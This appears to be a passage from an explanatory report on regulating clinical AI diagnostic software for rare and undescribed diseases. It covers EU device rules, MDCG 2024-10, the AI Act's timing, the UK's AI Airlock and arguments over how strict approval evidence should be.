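RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal from Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for a separate law covering AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Such a law would suit a tool like ThinkRare, whose rules depend on how one hospital codes its records.

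### The European rules

In the European Union, one binding regulation covers medical devices, which include most diagnostic software, and another covers laboratory tests. An independent organisation called a notified body normally has to review diagnostic software before the company can sell it. As in the United States, the company's evidence must support the software's stated purpose.

The regulation on laboratory tests is difficult to meet for unknown pathogens because it requires scientific validity, meaning an established link between what the test measures and a patient's condition. A company can show this link for influenza, but not for a virus that nobody has described. The regulation does let hospitals make and use their own tests under certain conditions, including that no equivalent commercial test meets their patients' needs. National authorities can also allow a device or test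 that has not completed the normal assessment onto their own market to protect public health.

In June 2024, the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the EU's national authorities, published guidance on devices for rare diseases (MDCG 2024-10). It defines an orphan device as one for a condition that affects no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU. The device must also fill a gap in the available options or be expected to work better than those options.

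The guidance allows limited clinical data before sale if the company can justify the gaps and show that it could not feasibly collect more in a reasonable time. The company still needs enough evidence, including non-clinical tests, to conclude that the device is safe and likely to help. It must tell users about the gaps and follow a plan to fill them once the device is in use.

That follow-up could take many years. If a disease has 300 new patients a year in the EU and one in ten attends a participating hospital, collecting 291 cases, the number used to test Viz HCM, would take nearly ten years. MDCG 2024-10 is also of little use for an undescribed disease, because a company cannot show how many people have it. The guidance interprets only the device regulation, so it does not cover laboratory tests.

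The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. They must make these systems resilient to errors and to faults in the environment where they operate, and must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The Act does not specifically require software to detect an unfamiliar disease, but this monitoring could reveal a change like the rise in sepsis alerts during COVID-19.

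As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028. The duties were therefore not yet binding on medical devices in December 2026.

### Britain's testing programme

The UK's medicines and devices regulator runs the AI Airlock, a supervised programme where it works through difficult questions about AI devices with companies. In the first round, a project from the company Newton's Tree examined how to monitor AI products across several hospitals and detect drops in performance. This matters for new diseases because a single hospital may see too few unusual cases to notice a problem. Taking part does not give a device approval or change the legal requirements it must meet.

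The documents discussed so far differ in legal force:

| Document or programme | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US device law and special controls | Binding | In force |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Not binding | Final |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Not binding | Draft, with a final version planned for fiscal 2027 |
| EU regulations on devices and laboratory tests | Binding | In force, with extra time for some older products |
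| MDCG 2024-10 | Not binding | In use |
| AI Act duties for medical devices | Binding once they apply | Not yet applicable |
| AI Airlock | None | A testing programme |

### How strict should the rules be?

Many companies worry that the rules will keep useful tools from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access and discourage investment, though it accepts that the framework could be either too strict or too lenient. The argument is strongest for rare diseases. If a regulator requires 300 cases and only 40 exist, a tool cannot be authorised, however well it works on those 40.

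The case for strict rules rests on COVID-19, when X-ray models relied on shortcuts and hospitals adopted Epic's Deterioration Index before any peer-reviewed study had tested it. A small test can easily miss such problems, so if regulators accept a test on 40 cases because no more exist, they will also approve some tools that fail.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments containing conflicting advice on its discussion paper. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* describes draft legislation from a US senator that would give the agency new powers over AI.

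The Tiger Tech authorisation and MDCG 2024-10 both allow a product to reach patients with limited data if the company collects more. This works only if the company finishes the study, the regulator withdraws a product that fails, and there is some way to discover missed cases. For the Tiger Tech armband, a PCR test could reveal missed cases among people who got a green light. No such test exists for a disease that nobody has described, so hospitals would have to keep images and samples to check later.

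The amount of evidence required should also depend on what happens when the software is wrong. Viz HCM can only add a referral, so its false alarms lead to follow-up tests, and patients it misses should still receive their usual care. Limited data may be enough for a rare-disease tool of that kind. Software that signs off X-rays without a radiologist removes a chance for a doctor to notice something new, so it should need much stronger evidence, including separate results for diseases excluded from its training data.
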